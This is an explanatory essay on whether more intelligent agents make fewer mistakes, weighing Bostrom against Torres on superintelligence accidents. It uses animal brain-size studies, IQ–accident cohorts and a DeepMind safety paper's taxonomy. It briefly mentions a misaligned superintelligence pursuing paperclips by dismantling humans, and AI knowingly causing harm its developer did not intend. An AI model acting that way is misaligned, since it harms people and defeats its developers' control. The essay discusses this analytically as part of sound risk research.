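# Does greater intelligence mean fewer mistakes? The evidence, and what it implies for accidents caused by a superintelligence

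## The question and how Bostrom and Torres answered it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Most writing on its dangers concerns its goals, and in particular whether it would pursue something incompatible with human survival. A smaller dispute concerns its competence. The question is whether a superintelligence with harmless or even benevolent goals would still cause disasters by accident, and whether it would cause more of them than people do. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, thought that such an agent would make fewer mistakes than humans. Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, replied that intelligence is only weakly connected to avoiding errors.

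### Bostrom's claim

In a chapter on strategy in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) claims that a superintelligence would lower the risk of accidents, because it would make fewer mistakes than people and would be better at recognising the need for precautions and at taking them. The claim is part of an argument about the order in which powerful technologies should arrive. Some technologies raise certain existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) and lower others. Bostrom argues that superintelligence would do both. It would bring a substantial existential risk of its own, but it would nearly eliminate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, since it could deploy countermeasures or settle space.

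If a superintelligence would handle engineered pathogens or nanotechnology more safely than people can, this last benefit gives humanity a reason to want superintelligence to arrive before those technologies. That reason is weaker if a superintelligence would be as accident-prone as its makers.

Of the benefits Bostrom lists, only the reduction in accidents depends on more intelligent agents making fewer mistakes. Another benefit, deflecting asteroids, depends on capability. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a critical review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Davis (2014) quotes his claim that a superintelligence ruling alone would end wars and technology races. That benefit would come from central control, so even a fairly error-prone ruler might achieve it. Davis calls these promised benefits "messianic" and objects that Bostrom treats great intelligence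 as virtual omnipotence.

Bostrom did not think a superintelligence would be free of error. A few pages earlier he describes an AI that is effective in most situations but badly wrong on one crucial matter, and he compares it to a quick-witted person who holds a false dogma with absolute conviction. The fault might lie in the AI's prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible worlds before seeing any evidence. An AI whose prior gives zero probability to an infinite universe will reject every theory that implies one, however much astronomical evidence accumulates, because no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Bostrom sees no obvious reason why an AI with such a flaw could not outmanoeuvre everyone else. He worries more about decision theory, the rules by which an agent turns beliefs and goals into choices, because an AI that starts with a sufficiently wrong decision theory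 may never see a reason to replace it.

Despite these worries, Bostrom hopes that enough evidence would overcome the effect of moderate faults in a prior, and that a superintelligence with sound fundamentals would gradually repair itself. So the claim about fewer mistakes seems to be about a well-built superintelligence, and he doubts that anyone will settle the foundations of epistemology in time for the first one.

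### Torres's reply

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that scholars of existential risk had catalogued dangerous tools but neglected the agents who might use them. Torres defines an agent as any entity, whatever its material, that can choose its own actions, so a superintelligence qualifies. Agents can cause a catastrophe through terror, when they intend the harm, or through error, when they do not. In the February 2016 essay *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, Torres credits this distinction to the astronomer Martin Rees and other writers on risk, and gives two examples of error: a state misreads its early-warning system as showing a nuclear attack and fires back, and well-intentioned amateur biologists let a lethal pathogen escape.

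The distinction depends on what the agent meant to do, and the harm can be equally great either way. Violent agents can also destroy more than they intended. A state that wants to subdue its rivals with nuclear missiles may misjudge how many it can launch without causing a nuclear winter that kills everyone. Torres thinks that far more agents might cause an existential catastrophe by accident than are likely to cause one on purpose.

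Torres treats superintelligence separately because a superintelligent agent with advanced technology would be so powerful that a single mistake could cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's answer is that greater intelligence makes such a mistake less likely. Torres disputes this by pointing to humanity's record. Humans have the most developed neocortex of any animal and the largest brains for their body size, yet they, rather than their less intelligent relatives, caused climate change and the loss of biodiversity. Humans once faced only a few improbable natural threats to their survival, and have unintentionally added many of their own. Torres concludes that "there isn't a strong connection between higher intelligence and the capacity to avoid errors", and calls this the "orthogonality thesis of fallibility".

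The name adapts the orthogonality thesis that Bostrom defended in 2012, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any goal. It implies a stronger claim than Torres's sentence makes. Orthogonal quantities are uncorrelated, so a modest tendency for more intelligent agents to make fewer mistakes would contradict the name but not the sentence. Torres also draws a bolder conclusion from the history of one species, which is limited evidence for it. If that history is a guide, a superintelligence might increase the number of existential risks, perhaps in ways that people could never understand, and even a friendly one could destroy humanity by accident.

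The argument from power looks stronger, and it doesn't depend on whether greater intelligence means fewer mistakes. Even if Bostrom is right that a superintelligence would make mistakes less often than people do, Torres could still be right that one mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### What "intelligent" means

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how intelligence is defined. Torres defines it as "the ability to acquire the means necessary to achieve one's ends", whatever the ends are, which is roughly what philosophers call instrumental rationality. An error is an action or belief that the agent would have rejected by its own standards had it known the facts or reasoned correctly. An agent that keeps misjudging facts and botching plans does not reach its ends, so it is not intelligent in Torres's sense. Under these definitions, smarter agents err less almost by definition,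 which is awkward for Torres because the thesis denies a strong connection between intelligence and avoiding error.

The definition doesn't quite guarantee that a more intelligent agent makes fewer mistakes. An agent may achieve its goals almost every time, yet its rare failures may be enormous. A more able agent also tends to attempt harder tasks, so it may make more errors overall even if it would make fewer on equal tasks. For example, a surgeon who accepts the cases that her colleagues refuse may lose more patients than they do, even if she would lose fewer on the same cases.

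Bostrom describes general intelligence as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of natural and abstract domains. This definition lists abilities rather than successes, so it leaves a little more room for error, but not much, because an effective ability to plan is one that produces plans that mostly work. The definition of superintelligence has the same problem. If avoiding accidents counts as a domain, an agent that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains almost certainly exceeds them in that one, since "virtually" allows few exceptions.

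The claim can be tested once intelligence means a score, such as an IQ, a chess rating, or a result on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems). High scorers could crash their cars as often as everyone else, and we would have to count crashes to find out. Torres switches to a measure of this sort when discussing the human record, using brain anatomy as a proxy for intelligence.

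Davis doubts that any single quantity can capture intelligence. He points out that nobody has a useful measure, or even a definition, of intelligence across animals, and that brain size seems to have little to do with differences in intelligence between people. If he is right, an AI could surpass humans in most fields but lag behind them in the one where an accident happens, and an overall score would hide the gap. Anyone who deploys AI faces the same question in practice, because they need to know how well a benchmark result predicts mistakes.

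### Error and misalignment

Misalignment is different from error. A misaligned agent competently pursues a goal that its makers did not intend. The usual example, which Torres repeats, is a superintelligence that, through its makers' mistake, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and takes human bodies apart for their atoms.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates error with an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. It would have acted differently if it had known the state of the line, whereas the paperclip maker would carry on even if it knew everything about people's wish to live.

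Their paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and sorts the dangers by the kind of remedy they call for. In misuse, a user deliberately directs the AI to do harm. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would. Google DeepMind (2025) called this category "accidents" in its post announcing the paper.

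Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a system with an "instinctive" bias and one that training has taught to believe honestly that some harmful action is good. Such a belief may well fail by the agent's own standards, which would make it an error under the definition above and misalignment under theirs. Bostrom's AI with its false dogma could be classed as either. Shah and colleagues concede that their categories overlap and leave gaps.

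Mistakes get the lowest priority that a paper can give: Shah and colleagues put them out of scope. Their reason is that a mistake involves no adversary. Standard safety engineering, testing for example, should therefore work as well on AI mistakes as it does on human ones, and it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They admit that this good record partly reflects how high they set the bar, since "severe" harm means an incident big enough to significantly harm humanity. They conclude that severe harm from AI mistakes is significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They do note four ways to reduce it further:

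- improve the AI's capabilities;
- keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes;
- use shields that verify the safety of the AI's actions;
- deploy in stages.

The advice to improve capabilities is Bostrom's claim turned into an engineering recommendation.

This ranking seems reasonable for the systems that the paper covers, which match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper leaves novel risks from superintelligence to future work, and the argument from safety engineering does not easily apply to those risks. Shah and colleagues assume that supervision gets harder as an AI's capability outgrows its overseer's, especially at machine scale and speed. A tester who cannot understand a plan may approve it despite a mistake. Engineers have also learned much of what they know about safety from past accidents, but Shah and colleagues write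 that we can't wait to observe severe risks before addressing them.

### Error rate, exposure and the path to catastrophe

Three quantities determine how much accident risk an agent poses: its error rate (the share of its decisions of a given kind that are errors), its exposure (the number of consequential decisions it makes), and the chance that an error, once made, becomes a catastrophe. Bostrom's claim concerns the first, and Torres's warning about a single mistake concerns the third.

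Neither Bostrom nor Torres says much about exposure, but Torres cites a calculation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a human brain sped up a million times would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, or more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day. If even a small part of that thinking ended in action, the agent would make far more decisions than any person, and it could make more errors in total even with a much lower error rate. Speed alone would not necessarily make those decisions better. Davis observes that a machine ten times as fast as another only saves time, since the slower one can do the same things if its users wait. An agent might lower its error rate if it used the extra speed to check its work, but it would raise its exposure if it used the speed to do more.

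The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, compares accidents to show how an error can become a catastrophe. A badly swung hammer hurts whoever is holding the nail, a car crash can injure pedestrians and the people in both cars, and a plane crash can kill hundreds. The damage depends on how much the agent controls and on safeguards such as backups, colleagues who can object, and time to reverse a decision. Davis's doubts about omnipotence are relevant because an AI with superb judgment but no access to the power grid cannot black out a city by mistake. He wants conventional programs, whose behaviour people understand very well, to run the grid and the nuclear weapons instead.

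An error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are random or systematic. Random error varies from one attempt to the next, like a bathroom scale that shows 69 kilos, then 72, then 70 for the same person. Systematic error, or bias, repeats in the same direction, like a scale that always reads two kilos too heavy. Averaging ten readings removes most of the random error but none of the bias. Similarly, a second attempt at a task, or a second copy of an AI that checks the first, will catch many random errors but miss a systematic one, because the copies share it. The AI that gives zero probability to an infinite universe has a systematic error that no amount of evidence can correct.

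If errors are random, the total risk of an accident grows with the number of decisions, because each one carries a small chance of a mistake at the wrong moment. A systematic error can be harmless for years until a situation arises in which it matters, and then every copy of the system in that situation makes the same mistake.

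## The most intelligent species and the dangers it has created

Torres's main evidence against Bostrom is the history of one species. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans are the most intelligent animals, judging by their neocortex (the outer layer of a mammal's brain, which does much of the work of perception and reasoning) and by their encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with what is usual for a body of that size.
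2. Humans caused climate change, the loss of biodiversity and most existential risks.
3. They did not intend any of this, so it was a mistake, at least "in a sense".
4. High intelligence therefore does not bring freedom from error.

The first premise depends on the quotient because humans would not rank first by the plain ratio of brain to body mass. A human brain is about 2% of body mass. Harvard University's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) mentions cockatoos that weigh a pound and have brains of about half an ounce, or roughly 3% of body mass.

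### How much danger humans have added

There are figures for both halves of the second premise. On biodiversity, *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* estimates that about 543 vertebrate species have been lost since 1900. At the background rate of the last two million years, only about 9 of the 29,400 species in that study would die out between 1900 and 2050.

The risk of human extinction is harder to estimate, since it has never happened. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have already survived to put a limit on the natural risk. It assumes that nature poses a constant yearly risk μ, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting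 that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, so the risk is probably below that too. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten chance corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000, so the true risk is probably lower still.

This calculation could be biased, because only survivors can do it. If science takes a very long time to develop, any species able to do the calculation will have a long past, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect. In their simplest model, where the ability to do science can arise by chance at any time, accounting for the effect raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two. The increase is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly, and so would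 have short histories. The method fails only if developing science early is close to impossible, which they think is implausible.

Man-made risks have no such track record, and estimates of them rely far more on speculation, according to the paper. Its example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious upper bound on natural risk.

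In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote that paper, estimates a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a natural event causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and about 1 in 6 that something man-made does. The natural figure is close to the lowest of the ceilings given above, since 1 in 870,000 a year is about 1 in 8,700 a century. The man-made figure is one author's judgement. More than half of it comes from the 1 in 10 chance he gives to a catastrophe caused by AI with goals that conflict with ours, and Torres could hardly use a forecast about AI as historical evidence of what AI will do. But Ord also gives nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, which makes each about ten times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as all natural events together.

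### Whether the conclusion follows

So the second premise looks sound, even if the exact numbers are uncertain. The inference from it to the conclusion is weaker, because the premise is about total harm and the conclusion is about the ability to avoid errors. Chimpanzees have not warmed the climate, but they have no power stations, so they could not warm it however poor their judgment was. A fair test would compare the error rates of humans and chimpanzees on similar decisions, which Torres does not attempt.

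The timing is also a problem for Torres's argument. Anatomically modern humans are at least 200,000 years old, but most of the new existential risks appeared within the last century or so. Human knowledge, machines and population changed noticeably in that century, but brain anatomy, which is the measure of intelligence in the first premise, did not. If the danger can grow so much while the brain stays the same, we can learn about power and exposure from that growth, but rather little about what a better brain would do with them.

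Torres's best reply is that human intelligence produced this power, since people invented the machines. Torres observes that human ingenuity and the threat of annihilation have risen together, and a superintelligence would presumably invent things too. This is a good reply as a forecast of danger, but it relies on the argument from power and does not defend the thesis about intelligence and error.

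The third premise does not distinguish between two kinds of unintended harm, those that people fail to foresee and those that they foresee but accept for the sake of something else. Only the first kind clearly involves an error in the sense used here, because someone who accepts a foreseen harm may have reasoned correctly by their own standards. Kennedy's odds suggest that he knew how dangerous the missile crisis was. Governments kept burning coal and oil long after scientists had warned them about the climate, and each had a reason to, since a country keeps the benefit of its own fuel but shares the warming with everyone else. States that build nuclear weapons because their rivals have them are in a similar position. These failures to cooperate can happen even when no one misjudges anything.

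Torres could answer that some of the record consists of simple mistakes. The 2009 swine flu pandemic may have originated in a laboratory mistake in the 1970s, and a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with H5N1, a bird flu strain that had killed 386 people since 2003. Experts in regulated laboratories made these mistakes, so intelligence and training do not rule out error. But Torres uses the cases to argue that hundreds of millions of hobbyists with home laboratories would be even more dangerous, partly because they would have almost no oversight and partly, it seems, because amateurs make mistakes more often than professionals. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the view that competence and error have little to do with each other.

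Torres could also say that if a species sees a disaster coming and still cannot stop it, its intelligence has not kept it safe, whatever we call the failure. Several superintelligences with different goals might race each other as states do. The argument is weaker for a superintelligence that rules alone.

Another objection is that Torres counts the dangers humans created but not the ones they learned to prevent. Torres concedes elsewhere in the same paper that a spacecraft could deflect an asteroid and that a vaccine could contain a pandemic. No other species can do either. But estimates of extinction risk support Torres's argument. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, and all natural risks together probably carry less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of human extinction each year. On the assumptions above, the missile crisis alone carried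 a far higher risk. Technology can also make natural events worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a government might mistake a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and that modern travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The balance might be quite different for harms short of extinction, such as deaths from infectious disease, but Torres's argument is about the largest harms.

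### Brain size and survival in animals

Humanity is a sample of one, but biologists have much larger samples if brain size can stand in for intelligence, as it does in Torres's first premise. Davis's doubts about that measure apply to all of these studies, and most of them are correlational, but they do compare animals that face similar dangers.

Road deaths come closest to errors in the sense used here, since a bird that flies into a car would presumably have acted differently if it had judged the car's speed correctly. *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents* (Møller and Erritzøe, 2017) examines 3,521 birds of 251 species that people had brought to a taxidermist in Denmark, mostly between 1960 and 2015. Erritzøe weighed the brains and checked the causes of death by autopsy. In the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for species, age and sex, the share of birds killed by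 traffic falls from 60% at the smallest relative brain size to zero at the largest. The weights of the liver, heart and lungs showed no such pattern, so the birds killed by traffic probably didn't just have small organs overall.

Some birds seem to understand traffic. Møller and Erritzøe describe earlier work on crows that feed on carrion in the road. The crows fly up when a car approaches in their lane but stay put when it is in the other lane.

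The study's weakness is that it included only dead birds, so it compares those killed by cars with those that died of other causes. The sample also depends on which dead birds people find and bring in. Birds killed by hunters could have distorted the comparison, but the result held when Møller and Erritzøe left them out.

Death rates in the wild avoid this problem. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) collected the yearly death rates of adult birds in 303 populations of 224 species. After allowing for differences between regions and between groups of related species, it found lower death rates in species with larger brains for their body size. It estimated brain size from close relatives for 40 of the species, but leaving those out made no real difference.

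Examples from Harvard University show how large the gaps can be. Between 6 and 12% of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35% of willow ptarmigan and 50% of spruce grouse, two ground-living birds of about the same weight with much smaller brains. These are striking cases and are weak evidence of the average effect. Cockatoos differ from grouse in many other ways, and a death rate includes deaths from cold, hunger and disease that good judgement could not have prevented.

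An experiment can separate brain size from some of those other differences. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* describes guppies that were bred for large or small brains and then exposed to predators. The large-brained females survived 13.5% longer on average than the small-brained ones, but the males showed no difference. The contrast between the sexes was statistically uncertain (*p* = 0.074), so it is weak evidence that brain size affects them differently. The benefit may also depend on how dangerous the surroundings are. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* reports on 486 small birds in Finland, where pygmy owls caught birds with smaller heads more often, but only when the risk from owls was high. Better-fed birds might have both larger heads and a better chance of escape, which could partly explain this result.

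This evidence gives Bostrom modest support. Animals with larger brains tend to have lower death rates, and in traffic this is probably because they misjudge less. The effect is not universal, and applying findings about guppies and crows to a superintelligence is a very large extrapolation.

### Why a larger brain can still endanger a species

Evidence from comparing mammal species seems at first to support Torres much more strongly. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) compared 474 species, about a tenth of all living mammals, and found that those with larger brains relative to body size tended to be in more danger. It used the Red List, which ranks species from "least concern" to "critically endangered".

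Large-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they reproduce slowly. A large brain takes a lot of energy to grow, so these mammals have longer pregnancies and wean their young later. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues used path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect from its effect through other traits, and found that brain size raised the risk through these two traits. They also put all the traits into one model. On its risk scale, a one-unit increase in the logarithm of pregnancy length went with a rise of 0.49 (95% interval 0.08 to 1.05), and the same increase for weaning age with a rise of 0.51 (0.16 to 0.81). The estimate for brain size itself was 0.41, but the interval ran from −1.07 to 2.11, so the data are consistent with a direct benefit, a direct harm or neither. Among primates, however, larger brains went with greater risk even after allowing for slow reproduction.

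Individuals of one species can be safer than those of another while their species is more vulnerable. Suppose that 50 in every 100 adults of one species die each year and 50 young replace them, while in a second species only 10 die and 10 replace them, so its adults are much safer. If hunters then kill an extra 10 in every 100 adults of both species each year, the first has to raise 60 young instead of 50, which it may manage. The second has to raise 20 instead of 10, which long pregnancies and late weaning make very hard. If it still raises only 10, it shrinks by about 10% a year and halves in less than seven years.

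The data on hunted animals fit this account. Among the 228 species in the sample that people hunt or otherwise exploit, longer pregnancy and later weaning were again associated with greater danger. Among 40 species that faced habitat loss without exploitation, no trait was significantly linked to danger, but only 11 of those species were threatened, so the test was weak. UABDivulga's *The size of birds' brains is key for their survival* (2007), a popular account that Sol wrote for his university in Barcelona, describes the same trade-off in small-brained birds such as ducks and partridges, which do well because they make up for their higher death rate by breeding more. Guppies seem to face the trade-off too. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which guppies bred for large brains had 19% fewer offspring.

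Other studies disagree about whether the benefits of a large brain outweigh its drawbacks. The biologist Abelson also found more endangered species among large-brained mammals, according to Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. But among extinct carnivores, he found that a larger brain had lowered the odds of extinction for most of them over the previous 40 million years. In University of Texas at Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores*, he suggests that humans have since changed the conditions completely. That can't fully explain the difference, because *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* reports that large-brained mammals also survived better in the Late Quaternary, a period that includes the spread of modern humans. Slow reproduction did not cancel their advantage. *Slowly but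 Surely*, a comparison of primates, reports that the young of larger-brained species survived better, which offsets at least some of the disadvantage of starting to breed late.

Even if the result for living mammals is right, it gives little support to Torres's thesis. Species move up the Red List mostly because people hunt them or clear their habitat, not because their members make mistakes. A slow-breeding species would suffer from hunting and habitat loss however well its members judged their surroundings. The mammals do illustrate that a low death rate doesn't protect a population from losses it cannot replace. This is closer to Torres's other argument, about the single mistake, because humanity has no second population from which to recover.

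## IQ and fatal accidents among Swedish conscripts

With people, researchers can use an intelligence test instead of brain size. The largest sample comes from Sweden, where the law required all young men except foreign citizens and those with severe disabilities to attend an examination for military service. Most were about 18 when they took the written test, which had four parts covering synonyms, following written instructions, spatial ability and technical ability. Researchers could link the scores to national registers of later hospital admissions and deaths.

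In *IQ in Early Adulthood, Socioeconomic Position, and Unintentional Injury Mortality* (2009), Batty, Gale and colleagues followed 1,116,442 of these men for an average of 22.6 years and examined deaths from accidents. In *Intelligence in early adulthood and subsequent risk of unintentional injury* (2010), Whitley, Batty and colleagues examined hospital admissions among 1,109,475 men over an average of 24 years. Few men die at these ages. A companion paper, *IQ in early adulthood and mortality by middle age* (2009), counted 14,498 deaths from all causes over about 20 years, and accidents caused only some of them. Injuries were far more common. In the 2010 study, 198,133 men (17.9%) were admitted to hospital at least once after an accident, most often a fall.

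### How much the risk differs

Batty and colleagues divided the men into four groups by IQ and compared the lowest with the highest using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which something happens in two groups, counting only people to whom it could still happen. Men in the lowest group died on the roads at 2.17 times the rate of men of the same age in the highest group.

Whitley and colleagues instead give the increase in risk for each standard deviation drop in IQ, or about 15 points. Their ratio of 1.25 for road accidents means that men with an IQ of 85 were hospitalised after road accidents at a rate 25% higher than men with an IQ of 100. The two columns below therefore cover different gaps in IQ, so a larger number in the first does not by itself mean that IQ matters more for deaths than for injuries.

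| Type of accident | Deaths: lowest IQ group compared with highest (95% interval) | Hospital admissions: per standard deviation lower IQ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 5.82 (4.25–7.97) | 1.53 (1.49–1.57) |
| Fire | 4.39 (2.51–7.77) | 1.36 (1.31–1.41) |
| Falls | 3.17 (2.19–4.59) | 1.17 (1.16–1.18) |
| Drowning | 3.16 (1.85–5.39) | no clear link |
| Road accidents | 2.17 (1.91–2.47) | 1.25 (1.23–1.26) |

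The lack of a link between IQ and hospital admissions for drowning may not mean much, because drowning was the rarest of the five causes of admission and many people who drown never reach a hospital.

For all accidental injuries together, the ratio was 1.15 per standard deviation (1.14 to 1.15), a very precise estimate of a fairly small effect. If a man of average IQ had an 18% chance of at least one hospital admission over the whole period, the same ratio would give a man with an IQ of 130 a chance of about 14%, and a man with an IQ of 70 about 23%. Test scores would therefore be a poor way to predict which conscripts would end up in hospital.

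These results contradict the name "orthogonality thesis of fallibility", but they count less against Torres's milder claim that the connection isn't strong. A ratio of 1.15 is weak by most standards, but a nearly sixfold difference in deaths from poisoning is not.

### Whether the curve flattens at the top

A superintelligence would be far beyond the human range, so it matters a lot whether the benefit of a higher IQ fades near the top of that range. If very bright men had the same accident rate as moderately bright ones, there would be little reason to expect even greater intelligence to reduce accidents further.

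Neither Swedish study found such a plateau. Batty and colleagues report that the risk of death fell across the full range of IQ for every type of accident, and Whitley and colleagues report a stepwise fall in the risk of injury, also across the full range. This favours Bostrom, although both studies have little information about people with extremely high IQs. Only about 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145, which would be roughly 1,500 men in a group of this size. At the average death rate, about 20 of them would have died from any cause during the follow-up, too few to show how accident risk changes with IQ in that range. A test for a trend can also give a clear result even if the risk falls steeply at first and then levels off.

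If the risk kept falling by a factor of 1.25 per standard deviation, a man with an IQ of 175, five standard deviations above average, would go to hospital after a road accident about a third as often as an average man. If he also drove four times as far, and his risk rose in proportion, he would go to hospital more often than the average man. Other drivers would cause part of his remaining risk, and his intelligence wouldn't make them more careful. This example only illustrates how greater exposure can outweigh a lower error rate, because nobody can measure an IQ of 175 reliably and the scale has no clear meaning for a machine.

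### Men and women in Scotland

Most studies of ability and accidents have used only men (Bonander, 2017). *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) included both sexes. It used the Scottish Mental Survey of 1947, in which about 94% of the children born in 1936 and registered at Scottish schools sat the same 45-minute reasoning test on one day in June. Calvin and colleagues traced 33,536 of the boys and 32,229 of the girls until the end of 2015, when the survivors were about 79.

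Each standard deviation increase in intelligence was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.81 for death from injury (95% interval 0.75 to 0.86), or about 1.23 per standard deviation decrease, the direction used in the Swedish figures. People in the top tenth of scores died from external causes (including suicide and accidents) at about half the rate of those in the bottom tenth. The link was about equally strong in men and women, except for suicide, where it appeared only in men.

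The strength of the link may depend on age. A formal test suggested that the ratio for injury deaths changed over the 68 years, and an earlier Scottish study that followed people from age 15 to 57 found a stronger link with external causes than with heart disease or cancer. Calvin and colleagues found a stronger link with heart disease than with external causes in their older group, and suggest that people die from different external causes at different ages. For example, bad judgement is a likely cause of a fatal crash at 18, but frail bones may matter more in a fatal fall at 78.

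### Why men with lower scores have more accidents

People with higher scores might notice hazards sooner and plan for them better, which is the explanation Bostrom needs. But they might also have safer jobs, live in safer places, drink less, or be in better health.

Social position can distort the comparison in two ways. Childhood poverty may both lower a man's test score and make him more likely to have accidents later, in which case intelligence plays no part. Alternatively, intelligence may protect a man by helping him get a desk job, where machinery can't injure him, though he may be no better at avoiding mistakes than a man in a sawmill.

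When Batty and colleagues adjusted for social position, the differences between the IQ groups hardly changed, so class explained little of the link between IQ and fatal accidents. They also found that IQ accounted for between 19% and 86% of the higher accident death rate among men from lower social classes or in lower-class jobs, depending on the comparison.

This makes social position an unlikely explanation for most of the result. However, *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample* (Iveson, Čukić and colleagues, 2017) warns that researchers usually measure social position through rough proxies, so adjusting for them may remove too little of its influence. A father's job title measures childhood circumstances less accurately than a four-part test measures ability, and statistical models tend to attribute more of an effect to whichever factor is measured better. Two men in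 the same occupational class can also face very different dangers at work and at home.

The Scottish data can't settle this for accidents. Calvin and colleagues had details of family background, such as the father's occupation and overcrowding at home, for only about 4,000 people. In that group they found no link between intelligence and deaths from external causes, probably because there were too few such deaths. They also compared pupils within the same school, which weakened the links between intelligence and the various causes of death, mostly by a small amount and never by more than 30%. That comparison may weaken the links too much, because some schools selected pupils by ability.

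Alcohol probably explains some of the difference. Calvin and colleagues cite a 37-year follow-up of Swedish conscripts that linked intelligence to alcohol-related deaths. In Finland, *Adolescents' health and health behaviour as predictors of injury death* followed 57,407 young people and used autopsy reports to identify deaths that involved alcohol. Alcohol was involved in 39 of the 136 accidental deaths, including 23 of the 87 road deaths, so it doesn't explain the other 97. The effects of alcohol are also hard to separate from those of poor judgement, because most people would call deciding to drive home drunk a mistake.

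Whitley and colleagues also counted complications of medical care, which sent 14,637 men to hospital, and found a ratio of 1.20 per standard deviation of lower IQ, slightly higher than the ratio for falls. Better perception of hazards can hardly be the main reason, because a patient under anaesthetic can't notice that the surgeon is about to slip. More likely, men with lower scores were in worse health and needed more treatment, although some may also have had trouble following a doctor's instructions. If poor health can produce a difference this large without any mistake by the man himself, it may also account for part of the difference in falls and road accidents.

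Mental health and emotional coping may matter as well as intelligence. *Mental health conditions are associated with increased risk of subsequent self-harm*, a study of two nations, links such conditions to later accidental injuries. Among Swedish men conscripted in 1969 and 1970, *Psychosocial Functioning and Intelligence Both Partly Explain Socioeconomic Inequalities in Premature Death* found that IQ and psychosocial functioning (roughly, how well a man coped socially and emotionally) together accounted for about 45–50% of the inequality in injury deaths between social groups.

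Researchers can largely rule out social class, as far as they measured it, as the whole explanation for the link. They can't tell from these records how much of the rest comes from noticing hazards and how much from drink, health or temperament. The records also lack any measure of exposure, such as kilometres driven or hours spent on ladders. Exposure can even rise with intelligence. Calvin and colleagues mention a Swedish finding that men with higher scores got skin cancer more often. They did not clearly find this in their own older group, perhaps because its members grew up before cheap flights to hot countries.

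### Patriot operators in the same simulated battles

A simulator can equalise exposure by giving everyone the same task. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, tested US Army soldiers who operated Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. The soldiers took written tests and fought simulated air battles in which they defended a single point, a wider area or a mixture of targets. The researchers compared the results with scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a general aptitude test for recruits.

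The army sorts these scores into categories. According to the National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994), category I covers percentiles 93 to 99 and category IV covers percentiles 10 to 30. A later review by RAND, the research organisation that published the Patriot study, gives the results by category:

| Measure | I | II | IIIA | IIIB | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
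| Chance of surviving the battle (%) | 68 | 58 | 46 | 37 | 26 |
| Hits on defended assets (maximum 28) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Hostile aircraft destroyed (maximum 78) | 53 | 51 | 48 | 45 | 42 |
| Missiles used for 10 tactically correct kills | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

Operators with higher scores did better on every measure, and moving up one score category helped at least as much as another year of experience. Safer neighbourhoods can't explain this, and alcohol is a much less likely explanation than it is for car crashes. The soldiers did differ in other ways, and higher scorers may have been more motivated or learned more from the same training. But learning more from the same training is a large part of how intelligence is supposed to reduce accidents.

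The results show no plateau at the top, but the figures (10, 11, 12, 13 and 14) are so evenly spaced that they look like the output of a fitted statistical model, which could hide a plateau. The best operators still let through 10 hits, only four fewer than the weakest. Some of those hits may have been impossible to prevent, so the figures measure performance rather than errors alone.

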